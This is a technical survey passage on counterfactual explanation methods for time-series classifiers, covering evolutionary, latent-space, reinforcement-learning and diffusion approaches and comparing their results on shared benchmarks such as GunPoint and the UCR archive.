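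Every method scores 0.99 on the plausibility test, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The test is meant to measure the proportion of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours that have the same predicted class as the counterfactual. But the printed formula subtracts that proportion from 1, so a high score would mean that almost none do.

In a longer version of the paper, from November 2025, Paredes Cetina and colleagues ran CONFETTI without the saliency map. It still found valid counterfactuals for more than 99% of the series, so it can be used when only the classifier's outputs are available. But the average L1 distance rose from 107 to 145 on FCN and from 111 to 168 on ResNet. Replacing the L2 distance in the objectives with DTW made no significant difference.

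### Several answers, and who chooses

Huang and colleagues argue that users learn more from several plausible alternatives than from one. Several alternatives can show that the classifier responds to more than one kind of change. An engineer can pick the candidate that changes the fewest time steps, while a doctor might prefer a longer edit that produces a realistic heartbeat, and neither has to run the search again with new weights.

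However, different trade-offs on a Pareto front are not necessarily different explanations. Suppose adding the bump to a Point series or filling in its dip would each flip the prediction, but adding the bump takes a smaller change to fewer steps. Adding the bump then dominates, and the search discards the other edit even though it would tell the user something new about the classifier. NSGA-II spreads its candidates out by their scores and doesn't check whether the edits occur in different places.

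A drawback is that the user has to choose a candidate, often without knowing which aim should matter most. Software can choose instead, as CONFETTI does with $\alpha$ and the TSEvo reimplementation does by taking the candidate with the smallest L1 distance. This brings back the fixed preference that the Pareto front was meant to avoid, although users can still compare the other candidates. A reasonable compromise would be to show two or three candidates that change different parts of the series.

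### Why each generation needs many queries

Mutation and crossover are random and lack the information a gradient gives about how to change every value at once. The only way to find out whether a new candidate has changed class is to run the classifier on it. With the default settings in tscf-eval, about 96% of the 52 candidates change in each generation, so the search needs roughly 5,000 queries over 100 generations and 25,000 over 500. The classifier can process one generation as a batch, but the next generation can't be produced until the results are in.

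TX-Gen tries every new segment with all four references, giving 400 new candidates per generation and about 20,000 queries over its 50 generations. For short series, this is no better than trying every combination of start, end and reference. An ECG200 series has 96 time steps and therefore only 18,240 combinations, while an ACSF1 series has 1,460 steps and about 4.3 million.

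## How do methods use learned models of realistic series?

An evolutionary search can use many of its queries on series that no sensor would record. Other methods train a model to generate series that resemble the training data, then search for the counterfactual only among the series it can produce.

### Autoencoders and latent space

The usual model is an autoencoder, which some plausibility measures also rely on. Its encoder network $E$ compresses a series $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and its decoder network $D$ rebuilds the full series from $z$. Training adjusts both networks so that $D(E(x))$ matches $x$ as closely as possible. The possible values of $z$ form the latent space. If $z$ has 8 numbers, it can't store all 150 values of a GunPoint series separately, so the networks have to rely on patterns the training series share, such as a rise followed by a plateau and a fall.

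For example, suppose every training series is a peak of the shape (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), multiplied by some height. The decoder then needs only one latent number, $z$, and is $D(z) = (0, z, 2z, z, 0)$. Suppose also that the classifier switches to the target class when the score $3x_2 + x_3 - 10$ becomes positive. The series (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) scores −5. Under L1, the smallest change that reaches the boundary raises the second value by about 1.67, which gives the lopsided series (0, 2.67, 2, 1, 0). A search over $z$ can only scale the whole peak, so it reaches the boundary at $z = 2$, with the series (0, 2, 4, 2, 0). The L1 distance rises to 4, but the result keeps the shape of the training series.

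The decoder is reliable only near the latent points of real series. At $z = 50$ it returns a series with a peak 100 units high, and a neural decoder can return almost anything that far from its training data.

### Latent-CF

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, reduced latent search to a very simple procedure:

1. Encode the original series as $z = E(x)$.
2. Decode $z$, run the classifier on the result, and compare the target probability with a desired value, such as 0.5 for the decision boundary.
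3. Move $z$ a small step in the direction that reduces the gap, using gradients through both the classifier and the decoder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap is within a tolerance, then return the decoded series.

Unlike Wachter's loss, this loss has no distance term, so the counterfactual stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops at the decision boundary.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on loan applications and images of handwritten fours and nines, not on time series. The table shows their image results. The first column of numbers gives the average density of the pixel values under the target class, so a higher density means a more typical image of that class.

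| Method | Density | Pixels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on the pixels | 0.105 | 97 |
| The same, with L1 divided by the MAD | 0.131 | 47 |
| Pixel search with an autoencoder in the loss | 0.129 | 16 |
| Latent-CF | 0.133 | 30 |

Latent-CF scores slightly better on density, but the measure treats each pixel separately, so it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. The third method, which uses the autoencoder as a penalty instead of a search space, changed about half as many pixels but took five times as long. Latent-CF's sparsity is also partly due to the images, because an autoencoder is unlikely to alter the black border around a digit. Most time series have no such border. On the loan data, Latent-CF changed all five continuous variables every time.

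### Glacier and its four constraints

Glacier (2024) grew out of a 2021 paper on latent search for time series. It can search either the raw series or a latent space, and the user can steer the changes towards particular time steps. In the version that tscf_eval provides, which omits the autoencoder, the loss is

$$L = w\,L_{\text{pred}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{prox}}$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the shortfall in the target probability and $L_{\text{prox}}$ is the distance from the original, with a separate weight for each time step. The four variants of *Glacier* differ in how they set those weights:

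| Variant | Where the search favours changes |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Anywhere in the series |
| Uniform | Nowhere, since it discourages every change equally |
| Example-specific | In segments chosen for this one series |
| Global | At time steps chosen once for the whole dataset |

The example-specific variant uses LIMESegment, a method that explains one prediction by altering parts of the series. The tscf_eval version cuts the series into about 11 segments at points where its behaviour changes. It then makes 100 copies, replaces randomly chosen segments in each with a smooth background signal, and fits a linear model that predicts the probability of the current class based on which segments remain. The quarter of segments with the lowest coefficients get a weight of 0, so changing them carries no penalty, and the rest get a weight of 1.

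A constraint that protects part of a series from change is harder to enforce when the search runs in latent space. One latent number usually affects many time steps, so the search may be unable to change an unprotected segment without also changing a protected one.

The main experiment covered 40 two-class UCR datasets, with series from 24 to 2,709 steps long. The classifier was LSTM-FCN, a network that combines convolutions with a recurrent layer. For each dataset, the researchers explained 50 test series with all four variants, using a convolutional autoencoder, a recurrent autoencoder and no autoencoder. They compared the results with those of Native Guide and two methods from Karlsson and colleagues, one for shapelet forests and one for nearest-neighbour classifiers. *Glacier* reports better proximity than all three and better compactness, meaning more of the series stayed the same. Its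 validity was comparable to the best competitor's, and the constraints improved some measures but worsened others.

Two of those competitors were built for their own kind of classifier, so their counterfactuals had to cross a different decision boundary, and the distances are not strictly comparable. Glacier also had lower validity in later tests. It flipped no GunPoint predictions in the soft-DTW comparison described earlier, and Li and colleagues found that its autoencoder version had zero validity on some datasets. One possible cause is that a step size and iteration limit that let the search reach the boundary on one dataset are not enough on another.

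### Arranging the latent space by class

An ordinary autoencoder learns to rebuild series without using their class labels, so Gun and Point series may be mixed together in its latent space. Some newer methods separate the classes during training.

Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *GenFacts*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which also pushes the latent points towards a standard normal distribution. This leaves fewer empty regions between them. They added a contrastive loss that pulls latent points of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The search for a counterfactual then minimises

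$$-\lambda_1 \log f_{y'}(D(z)) + \lambda_2 \lVert D(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_3 \lVert z \rVert_2^2$$

The last term keeps $z$ near the centre of the latent space, where the decoder was trained on the most data. Seifi and colleagues first started the search at the encoding of the original series, but the search succeeded more often and converged faster when it started at the average of the latent points of the nearest neighbours in the target class.

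Seifi and colleagues tested GenFacts on hand gestures recorded by radar. It flipped every prediction, and 87.5% of its counterfactuals passed a plausibility test, compared with 71.9% for Multi-SpaCE and 68.8% for CoMTE. The 18.7% gain reported in the abstract is over CoMTE, and the lead over Multi-SpaCE, the best baseline, is 15.6 percentage points. These percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 32 gestures, in which case the lead would be five gestures. GenFacts made larger changes, with an average L1 distance of 97.5, against 28.8 for Multi-SpaCE. The researchers computed both plausibility and distance on summary statistics of each series, such as its moments and correlations, rather than on the raw values.

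Removing the last term of the loss lowered plausibility to 68.8%, below that of Multi-SpaCE, which copies values from a real neighbour. The search therefore had to stay near the latent points of real data, because decoding from a latent space was not enough to make the series realistic.

CELT, which Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues (2026) presented in *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* at the AISTATS conference in May, also organises the latent space during development. Series of the desired class form clusters, and all other series lie further away. Allowing several clusters avoids a weakness of TimeX, which could collapse a class with several distinct patterns into one average. When a user asks for an explanation, CELT edits as few segments as possible, using the clusters as a guide. In a GunPoint series, it could ideally add the bump at the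 holster and leave the plateau alone, whereas moving a point in an ordinary latent space tends to change the whole curve.

CELT works with classifiers that have no gradients, and with one-class models, which learn what normal data look like and label everything else abnormal. Yamaguchi and colleagues formulate both phases as optimisation problems that apply to one-class and ordinary classifiers alike. This defines "fewest segments" precisely, but only within the latent space that CELT has learned. It doesn't rule out a smaller edit among all possible series, and a different latent space could give a different minimum. Experiments on UCR datasets support the method's effectiveness.

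### Learning a policy instead of searching each time

All of these methods run a new search for every series. Li and colleagues instead trained a network that outputs a counterfactual directly, so what it learns from one series carries over to the next. An earlier method, CFRL, did this for tabular data, also in a latent space.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards. It has three networks besides the classifier: an autoencoder, trained first and then fixed, an actor and a critic. Each training step works as follows:

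1. Pick a training series $x$ and a target class $y'$, and encode the series as $z$.
2. Give the actor $z$, the current class and the target class. It outputs a new latent point $z'$.
3. Add a little random noise to $z'$, so that training also covers points the actor would not have chosen.
4. Decode the point and run the classifier. The reward $R$ is 1 if the predicted class is $y'$ and 0 otherwise.
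5. Store the attempt and its reward in a memory called the replay buffer.

The reward alone can't train the actor. It stays at 0 while a series approaches the boundary and then jumps to 1, so it has no useful gradient. The critic $Q$ supplies one. It learns to predict the reward of a latent point by minimising $(Q - R)^2$ over stored attempts. If points near 0.2 on some latent axis have earned 0 and points near 0.8 have earned 1, the critic's prediction rises smoothly between them, and its slope tells the actor which way to move. The actor minimises

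$$-Q + \lambda \left( 0.5\,\lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 \right)$$

where $x' = D(z')$ is the decoded counterfactual. The classifier only has to return a label, so the method works with black-box access.

With $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, the printed formula seems to penalize changes too heavily. Changing ten values by 0.5 each would add 5 to the loss, while flipping the prediction can lower it by only about 1, so the actor's loss would usually be lower if the class stayed the same. The code probably averages the distances over the time steps.

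Li and colleagues tested the method on 13 UCR datasets and trained it for 50,000 steps on each. They tried autoencoders with 8, 16, 32 and 64 latent dimensions and kept the one with the lowest reconstruction error. The baselines were Wachter's method, TimeX, Info-CELS and the autoencoder version of Glacier.

The policy flipped between 80% and 100% of predictions on each dataset, with a mean and median of about 95%. TimeX and Info-CELS often came close to 100%, but fell below 70% on some datasets. The policy's advantage is therefore its consistency across datasets rather than the highest validity. It makes only one attempt per counterfactual, so it has no search to continue if that attempt fails to flip the prediction.

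Its outlier scores were low on all three detectors, averaging about 0.15 with an Isolation Forest and close to 0 with LOF and a One-Class SVM. The baselines' Isolation Forest scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Glacier reached 1.0 on all three detectors, even though it also decodes its counterfactuals from a latent space. The policy's latent points $z'$ can only contain numbers between −1 and 1, which may explain part of the difference.

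The policy's counterfactuals had larger L1 and L2 distances than those from Wachter's method, TimeX and Info-CELS, because the decoder spreads each edit over many time steps. Their largest change at any one step was similar to that of TimeX and Info-CELS, but larger than that of Wachter's method. On GunPoint, they kept the rise and fall of the hand more smoothly than the baselines did. Some small irregularities remained, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the autoencoder.

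A policy can achieve high validity and low outlier scores without learning to make a small change to each series. For example, an actor that ignored its input and always returned the same typical Gun series would flip nearly every Point prediction and get a low outlier score. Dividing each distance by the distance to the nearest unlike neighbour, as Delaney and colleagues did, would help to rule this out. The 13 datasets also have only two classes each, so the tests don't show whether the actor can target one class among several.

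The replay buffer lets the critic learn from the same attempt many times, including attempts by earlier versions of the actor. It mattered mainly for realism. Without it, outlier scores rose and varied much more, while distances barely changed. The lowest flip rate on any dataset also fell from about 80% to 50%, although the median was slightly higher.

Small training sets are a concern for the autoencoder. TwoLeadECG has only 23 training series, so 50,000 training steps use each one about 2,000 times. More steps train the actor further on those 23 series but add no new examples. After training, producing a counterfactual takes milliseconds, which is useful when there are thousands of series to explain.

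### Reinforcement learning without training data

An autoencoder has to be trained on example series, which privacy or other restrictions can make unavailable. *Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time-Series without Training Datasets* (Sun, Aoki and Wilson, 2024) presents CFWoT, a method for such cases. It requires only the series to be explained and the ability to query the classifier.

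CFWoT trains a new policy network for each input. An episode starts from the original series. The policy chooses a small change, the classifier evaluates the result, and the process repeats until the class flips or the episode reaches a maximum length. The reward combines the classifier's output with a penalty for distance. After each episode, CFWoT updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ at every step $i$ by

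$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G_i\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability of choosing change $a_i$ for series $x_i$, $G_i$ is the total reward from that point on, and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula leaves out the discount on later rewards. Changes that led to a high total reward become more likely in the next episode. CFWoT takes the gradient of the policy, so it needs neither a critic nor a differentiable classifier. At the end, it returns the closest valid series from all the episodes.

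CFWoT lets users forbid changes to some features, penalize changes to others more heavily, and specify how one feature affects another. In experiments on eight real-world multivariate datasets with five kinds of classifier, it made significantly fewer and smaller changes than four baselines that could use the training data. *No $D_{train}$* (Sun, Aoki and Wilson, 2025) presents a later version called NTD-CFE.

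Small changes are easier to find when the result doesn't have to resemble real data. Sun and colleagues define a plausible counterfactual as one that satisfies the causal constraints, whether or not it looks like a series in the dataset. CFWoT can also use an in-distribution detector to reject candidates, but the detector must be supplied, and building one normally takes data. Without a detector or suitable constraints, CFWoT can produce the isolated spikes that autoencoders help to avoid.

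### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a new example by starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting a little of the noise that a network predicts. To train the network, researchers add random noise at many levels to real examples, and the network learns to predict what was added. An ordinary diffusion model works on the full-length series, whereas latent search compresses the series to a few numbers.

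To make a counterfactual, the method starts from the original instead of pure noise. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the procedure for images, where most of this work has taken place. The first step adds noise only up to some level $\tau$:

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{a_\tau}\; x + \sqrt{1 - a_\tau}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $a_\tau$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The model then removes the noise step by step, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. Concretely, it replaces the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ with

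$$\hat\varepsilon - s\,\sqrt{1 - a_\tau}\;\nabla \log f_{y'}(x_\tau)$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the steering. A version called classifier-free guidance trains the diffusion model on class labels and needs no gradient from a classifier. Its output is then typical of the labelled class, so somebody still has to check that the classifier being explained agrees.

The noise level determines how much of the original series survives. At $a_\tau = 0.5$, the values of a GunPoint series shrink to 71% of their original size and gain noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. The rise and the plateau are still visible, but a small bump near the start may not be. This suits the task when fine details separate the classes, as they do in GunPoint, because the model has to regenerate those details anyway. But it will also regenerate details unrelated to the class, such as the exact wobble of the actor's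 arm.

In guided diffusion, the guidance must be strong enough to change the series' class, but guidance that is too strong can make the series unrealistic. *Counterfactual Probabilistic Diffusion with Expert Models* (2025), which applies this method to time series, calls the choice of guidance strength a key bottleneck.

That paper, like much of the work on diffusion and time series, uses "counterfactual" in the causal sense and predicts how a series would have developed under different circumstances. Similarly, *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) generates traffic data for snow on days warmer than 22°C. Neither task involves flipping a classifier's prediction, so good results on these tasks show that diffusion models can generate time series under specified conditions, but not that they can find small changes that move a series across a decision boundary.

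### Reconstruction error and hidden edits

Learned models can change parts of a series that don't affect the classifier's decision, which is the main objection to them. In the five-step example, suppose the original is (0, 1, 2, 1, 0.6), with a flicker at the end. The encoder still finds a peak of height 1, and the decoder returns (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), so the flicker disappears before the search begins. The final counterfactual is (0, 2, 4, 2, 0). A reader would see a change at the last step and might think it mattered, although the classifier gives that step no weight.

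Irrelevant changes are hard to tell from relevant ones by eye, whatever causes them. *ExECG* (2026), a toolkit for explaining classifiers of heart recordings, includes a counterfactual that raises the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. Some of its changes are clinically relevant, but it may also contain irregular shapes that aren't directly attributable to atrial fibrillation.

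Reconstruction alone can flip the prediction. If the classifier did respond to the last step, removing the flicker might be enough to change the class, and the search would report success without having changed the latent code. To prevent this, Seifi and colleagues train their VAE to keep the classifier's output the same before and after reconstruction. The decoder may still lose details, but training penalises it for losing those the classifier uses. For other methods, a simple check is to compare the classifier's outputs for $x$ and $D(E(x))$.

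Another remedy is to decode the latent points before and after the search, and add only the difference to the original:

$$x' = x + D(z') - D(z)$$

In the example this gives (0, 2, 4, 2, 0.6), which keeps the flicker. However, $x'$ no longer comes straight from the decoder, so it may be less realistic, and its class needs checking again. CELT's segment edits address the same problem by limiting where changes can occur.

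Equal steps in the latent space $z$ can also change the decoded series by very unequal amounts. Ignoring this when choosing a path through latent space can produce unnatural results, according to *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*. The paper proposes measuring distance with a Riemannian metric, which varies from place to place, to account for the decoder's curvature.

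None of these remedies helps with edits that the decoder can't produce. Suppose the classifier adds ten times the last value to its score. Raising that value from 0 to just over 0.5 would now change the original peak's predicted class, but every series from the decoder ends in 0. The latent search would still return a taller peak, and the user wouldn't learn that changing only the last value is enough to change the class. A decoder trained on very few examples could also fail to produce a rare but real gesture.

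*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* avoids reconstruction error by searching the raw series instead of using a generator, but it pulls the series towards real neighbours, which still discourages unusual edits. A cardiologist who wants to compare two believable heartbeats loses little if the method never shows an impossible one. But an engineer looking for faults in the classifier may need to see impossible series, and should also search the raw values. If that search finds a much smaller change than the latent search does, the classifier may be reacting to patterns that the learned model can't represent.

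## How do the methods compare on the same data?

Most results so far come from papers that introduced a method and tested it against a few older ones. Each paper used its own datasets, classifier and measures, so their scores are hard to combine. In 2024, Kan and colleagues ran the first broad benchmark, with six methods, 20 univariate and 10 multivariate datasets, and three classifiers.

### The set-up of the 2024 benchmark

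The baseline was the unedited nearest unlike neighbour. Native Guide ran only on univariate series and CoMTE only on multivariate ones, while SETS, TSEvo and Wachter's method can handle both. Kan and colleagues picked methods whose available code worked with PyTorch, a neural-network library. They included no method that searches a latent space.

The univariate datasets cover all nine categories of the UCR archive, from heartbeats to household appliances. They have two to 60 classes, and their series are 24 to 2,709 time steps long. Two of the classifiers, FCN and InceptionTime, are convolutional networks, which slide the same filters along the whole series. The third is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has separate weights for every time step.

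For each measure, Kan and colleagues ranked the methods on every dataset and averaged the ranks. Ranking makes datasets with different scales comparable, but it discards the size of the differences between methods. For example, if one of two methods makes changes that are 1% smaller than the other's on 11 datasets and twice as large on the other nine, it gets the better average rank. They also tested which differences in rank were too large to attribute to chance.

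| Measure | Univariate: did well | Univariate: did badly | Multivariate: did well | Multivariate: did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Neighbour, Native Guide, TSEvo | Wachter, SETS | Neighbour, CoMTE, TSEvo | SETS |
| L1 and L2 distance | Wachter, Native Guide | SETS, neighbour | SETS, TSEvo | CoMTE |
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | Native Guide; neighbour on the MLP | SETS | No clear winner | – |
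| Visibly changed points | Wachter, TSEvo | SETS | SETS, TSEvo | CoMTE |
| Number of segments | Native Guide, neighbour | TSEvo, Wachter | SETS, CoMTE | – |
| Plausibility | Neighbour, Native Guide | TSEvo | Neighbour, CoMTE | SETS, TSEvo |

### Why the methods ranked as they did

**Validity.** The neighbour, Native Guide and TSEvo flipped every univariate prediction. Native Guide can always fall back on the whole neighbour. TSEvo's result is more surprising, because flipping the class is only one of its three objectives and Huang and colleagues found that it flipped between 7% and 56% of predictions. Kan and colleagues attribute their result to the algorithm's design, but the two studies may have run TSEvo for different lengths of time or picked the final series from the Pareto front differently.

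**Distance and sparsity.** Wachter's method did well on L1 and L2 because the only competing term in its loss is the one for flipping the class. It also slightly beat TSEvo on the number of changed points, even though TSEvo minimises that number directly. This is partly because Kan and colleagues ignored changes below 0.25% of the series' range, which excludes most of the edits that Wachter's method makes. SETS did badly because it usually has to replace several shapelets before the class flips.

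On the MLP, the neighbour ranked best for L-infinity, the largest change at any time step, even though it replaces the entire series. This may be because the MLP has separate weights for each time step, so the other methods can flip the output with a tall spike at one influential step, as in a linear classifier. Native Guide could not run on the MLP but ranked first on both convolutional networks.

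Most of the differences in L-infinity were not statistically significant. Delaney and colleagues had also found smaller maximum changes with Native Guide than with Wachter's method, but the two results are not fully independent because Kan and colleagues used Delaney's implementation of Wachter's method.

**Segments.** Native Guide copies one block and the neighbour replaces the whole series, so each edit should count as one segment. Kan and colleagues ignored gaps of up to 1% of the series length, but longer stretches where the two series nearly coincide still split an edit into several segments. Native Guide had slightly fewer segments than the neighbour because a shorter copy has fewer such stretches. TSEvo and Wachter's method have no term that discourages scattered edits.

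The neighbour ranked first on plausibility, which was almost guaranteed because the score measures distance from the training series in the classifier's internal representation, and the neighbour is itself a training series. Native Guide came second on the convolutional networks, probably because it combines two real series. TSEvo did badly on all three classifiers. Kan and colleagues suspect the cause is its mutations, which paste in windows from random series of another class.

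SETS ranked low on plausibility with FCN but fairly well with the other two classifiers, although it tries to use the same shapelets with all three. Each classifier learns different features and arranges the series differently in its representation. A plausibility rank from this benchmark therefore depends on the classifier as well as the counterfactuals.

SETS went from one of the worst methods on distance to the best when Kan and colleagues moved to multivariate data, but this is probably not a real improvement. SETS has to split its mining time among the channels, so it can make only limited changes. On some datasets it flips only a few predictions, likely the ones that needed little change. CoMTE always succeeded but made large edits, as expected for a method that swaps whole channels.

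### Four answers for one GunPoint series

Kan and colleagues plotted the counterfactuals of four methods for series 105 of GunPoint:

| Method | What changes on the plot | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | A zigzag at two time steps on the falling edge | Small L1 and L2, fairly large L-infinity, far from the training data |
| Native Guide | The whole peak | Larger L1 and L2, low L-infinity, close to the training data |
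| TSEvo | A small bump on the falling edge, a sudden change near step 110 and several other edits | Fairly small distance, many segments, far from the training data |
| SETS | A ditch, then high values and a gap near step 135 | Far from both the original and the training data |

Each of these counterfactuals, seen alone, would lead a reader to a different theory of the classifier. The zigzag suggests that the classifier responds to roughness as the hand comes down. Native Guide's edit suggests that the peak matters, but replaces so much of it that the reader can't tell which part. TSEvo's edit has no obvious interpretation. These theories could all be correct, because a series can lie close to the decision boundary in many directions, and each method moves it in a direction that fits the method's own definition of a small change.

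None of the four changes is simply the bump at the holster that people use to tell the classes apart. The ditch SETS produced could be an exaggerated copy of the other known clue, the dip near the end of a Point series. If so, SETS found a sensible feature and then spoiled it by rescaling.

SETS did better in the second case study, a series from the Chinatown pedestrian counts. Wachter's method added a sudden crowd at 7 p.m., larger than any at that hour in the training data. Native Guide replaced the counts from midnight to 4 a.m., which clearly shows that on weekends more people are out at midnight and the streets then gradually empty. SETS inserted a decline between 1 and 10 a.m., which shows much the same pattern. TSEvo also changed the counts around midnight, along with all those from noon until late at night.

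SETS probably did better on Chinatown because every series starts at the same hour, so a shapelet from one day fits at the same position in another. GunPoint actors, by contrast, raise and lower their hands at slightly different times.

When people have to read the explanation, Kan and colleagues recommend the copying methods, with Native Guide for univariate series if the classifier's weights are available and CoMTE for multivariate ones. They suggest Wachter's method and TSEvo for locating the decision boundary, which may expose spurious features the classifier has learned. This advice fits both case studies. The zigzag is useless as a description of a gesture, but an engineer would want to know that two odd values can change the label.

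### The 2026 bake-off

A second comparison on shared data, published by Li and colleagues in 2026, covers only univariate series. It groups the methods by their underlying principles and scores them on properties including validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Across a varied set of datasets, no current method achieves all of these at once.

The main conclusion of the 2024 benchmark was that no method led on every measure. Native Guide probably came nearest to doing so on univariate data. It always flipped the prediction, ranked second on L1 and L2 distance, changed few segments, and scored well on plausibility. However, it was not among the leaders on the number of changed points, and it could not run on the MLP.

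The two studies agree only about existing methods, so a better one may still be possible. Their agreement is partly to be expected, because the closest series across the decision boundary is often unrealistic. The bake-off also doesn't test the 2024 multivariate rankings, which are based on only four methods.

### Ten percent or seventy percent?

Schlegel and Seidl wrote their March 2026 survey alongside CFTS, a software library that offers two dozen methods through one interface. In their own tests, evolutionary methods altered as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could alter over 70% of the time steps by very small amounts.

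This seems to contradict Kan and colleagues, who found Wachter's method slightly sparser than TSEvo. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as a change. In the GunPoint example, Wachter's method altered all 150 time steps, but only two of them visibly. A strict count therefore gives 100%, while counting only visible changes gives about 1%. The strict count suits a reader who wants to know what the algorithm did, and a count with a threshold is closer to what a person sees.

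The 10% is also at the favourable end of a wide range. TSEvo's averages ran from 13% to 99% in the tests by Huang et al. and Paredes Cetina et al.

The survey also contains a table that rates six families of methods from low to very high on validity, temporal coherence, sparsity, realism and computational cost. Schlegel and Seidl describe it as qualitative, based on published results and their own understanding of the methods. Some of its ratings fit poorly with measurements:

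- It rates the realism of evolutionary methods as medium to high, but TSEvo did badly on plausibility with every classifier in the 2024 benchmark. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* likewise notes that TSEvo gives no explicit guarantee of plausibility.
- It rates optimisation as cheap, yet Wachter's method timed out on six of the 13 multivariate datasets that Kan and colleagues first chose.
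- It gives hybrid methods a high rating for all four aspects of quality, which is hard to reconcile with the bake-off.

A hybrid combines ideas from several families. Time-CF, for example, finds the most informative shapelets in a series and replaces them with segments from synthetic series generated by TimeGAN, a generative network. The survey also classes MG-CF as a hybrid, but MG-CF never checks whether the class has changed, so a high validity rating for it is doubtful.

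Broad ratings like these are still useful for choosing which methods to try first. The table below compares the same families by what each one needs and how it tends to fail. Chukwu and colleagues point out that methods differ widely in what they modify, from single time points to segments or entire channels. What a method modifies often predicts its typical failure.

| Family | Access needed | What it edits | Main strength | Typical failure |
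|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter, TimeX) | Gradients, or many queries to estimate them | Any value, or values inside a chosen segment | Small distance from the original | Spikes, or faint changes everywhere |
| Copying from a neighbour (Native Guide, CELS, CoMTE) | Training data; often gradients or a saliency map | A window, a weighted set of time steps, or whole channels | Values from real recordings | Edits larger than necessary; jumps at the seams |
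| Shapelets and motifs (SETS, MG-CF) | Training data and queries | Stretches typical of a class | Changes that a person can recognise | No usable shapelet, or one in the wrong place |
| Evolutionary search (TSEvo, Sub-SpaCE, TX-Gen) | Many queries, and usually training data | Windows, masks or segments | Several trade-offs to choose from | Slow; unrealistic unless the objectives include plausibility |
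| Latent search (Latent-CF, Glacier, GenFacts) | Training data for an autoencoder; usually gradients | A compressed code, so often the whole curve | Smooth, coherent shapes | Irrelevant changes from the decoder |
| Reinforcement learning with a latent space (Li and colleagues' policy) | Training data and queries | A compressed code | One quick attempt per series after training | Larger changes; no second attempt if the first fails |
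| Reinforcement learning without data (CFWoT) | Queries only | Individual values, within the user's constraints | Works when the training data are private | Can produce isolated spikes |

The access column depends on the version of the method. Schlegel and Seidl list Native Guide as a black-box method, while Kan and colleagues stress that it needs the classifier's weights. Both can be right, depending on which saliency map Native Guide uses.

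### What TSCFEval measures

The benchmark, the survey and the individual papers all define sparsity and plausibility differently. TSCFEval, the 2026 toolkit that counts edited segments and their lengths, tries to fix this with 11 standard measures. Besides the usual ones, they include:

- **Controllability:** how easily someone can undo the counterfactual by changing a single feature back.
- **Robustness:** how stable the results are when the input changes slightly.
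- **Diversity:** how much several counterfactuals for the same series differ from one another.
- **Confidence:** how sure the classifier is about the original and about the counterfactual.

TSCFEval can also select test series across a range of classifier confidence. A series classified with low confidence usually lies near the decision boundary and needs only a small change to switch class, so a test set full of such series would give every method a good distance score.

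The TSCFEval toolkit can combine the measures into one weighted score, but the winner may depend on the weights. Suppose method A scores 1.0 for validity and 0.4 for closeness, and method B scores 0.8 for both. With equal weights, B wins by 0.8 to 0.7. If validity gets a weight of 0.8 and closeness 0.2, A wins by 0.88 to 0.8. The toolkit therefore also offers a Pareto analysis, which needs no weights, and a Friedman test, which checks whether the methods' average ranks over many datasets differ by more than chance would explain.

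Its documentation describes measuring tools but does not rank the methods. The software includes seven: Native Guide, CoMTE, SETS and TSEvo from the 2024 benchmark, plus CELS, Glacier and LatentCF++, a later version of Latent-CF. Running all seven on the UCR archive would fill a gap in the 2024 benchmark, which had no latent-space methods.

### Default settings and untuned baselines

Kan and colleagues kept each method's default settings with a few exceptions. They raised the weight on flipping the class in Wachter's method from 0.1 to 10, because the default rarely produced valid counterfactuals. They also removed Native Guide's 500-step limit on the length of the copied window, which could make the method fail on long series despite its theoretical guarantee. The limit doesn't explain the 56% success rate that Li and colleagues reported for Native Guide on CBF in *Info-CELS*, because CBF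 series have only 128 steps.

The same was not done for SETS, although Kan and colleagues suspected that its default settings were too strict. Its poor ranks may therefore be due as much to those defaults as to the idea of swapping shapelets.

Studies also run the same method with different amounts of computation. *GALACTIC* (2026), which explains why a series falls into one cluster and not another, used TSEvo as a baseline but capped it at 10 generations because the default of 500 was infeasible for a large evaluation. *ConceptCF* and Paredes Cetina and colleagues ran it for 100 generations. A weak result after 10 generations is poor evidence of what TSEvo can do after 500, although being too slow to run at its default setting is a real problem.

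Papers can also test different versions of the same baseline, as happened with Glacier. *ConceptCF* changed Glacier and Sub-SpaCE to use its own autoencoders and turned off early stopping to make the comparison fair. *GALACTIC* ran Glacier without an autoencoder, reasoning that a preference for realistic series can make the edits larger. Each choice makes sense for its own experiment. Most such comparisons also favor the new method, because researchers tend to tune their own method and leave the others at their defaults.

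### Scores that leave out failures

Distance and plausibility can be measured only when a method returns a counterfactual, so averaging them over the successes favours methods that succeed only on easy series. Suppose ten series need changes of size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Method A finds the smallest change every time, so its average is 5.5. Method B finds counterfactuals for only the three easiest series, and each change is twice as large as it needs to be. Its changes are 2, 4 and 6, so its average is 4, which is lower than A's even though B does worse on every series.

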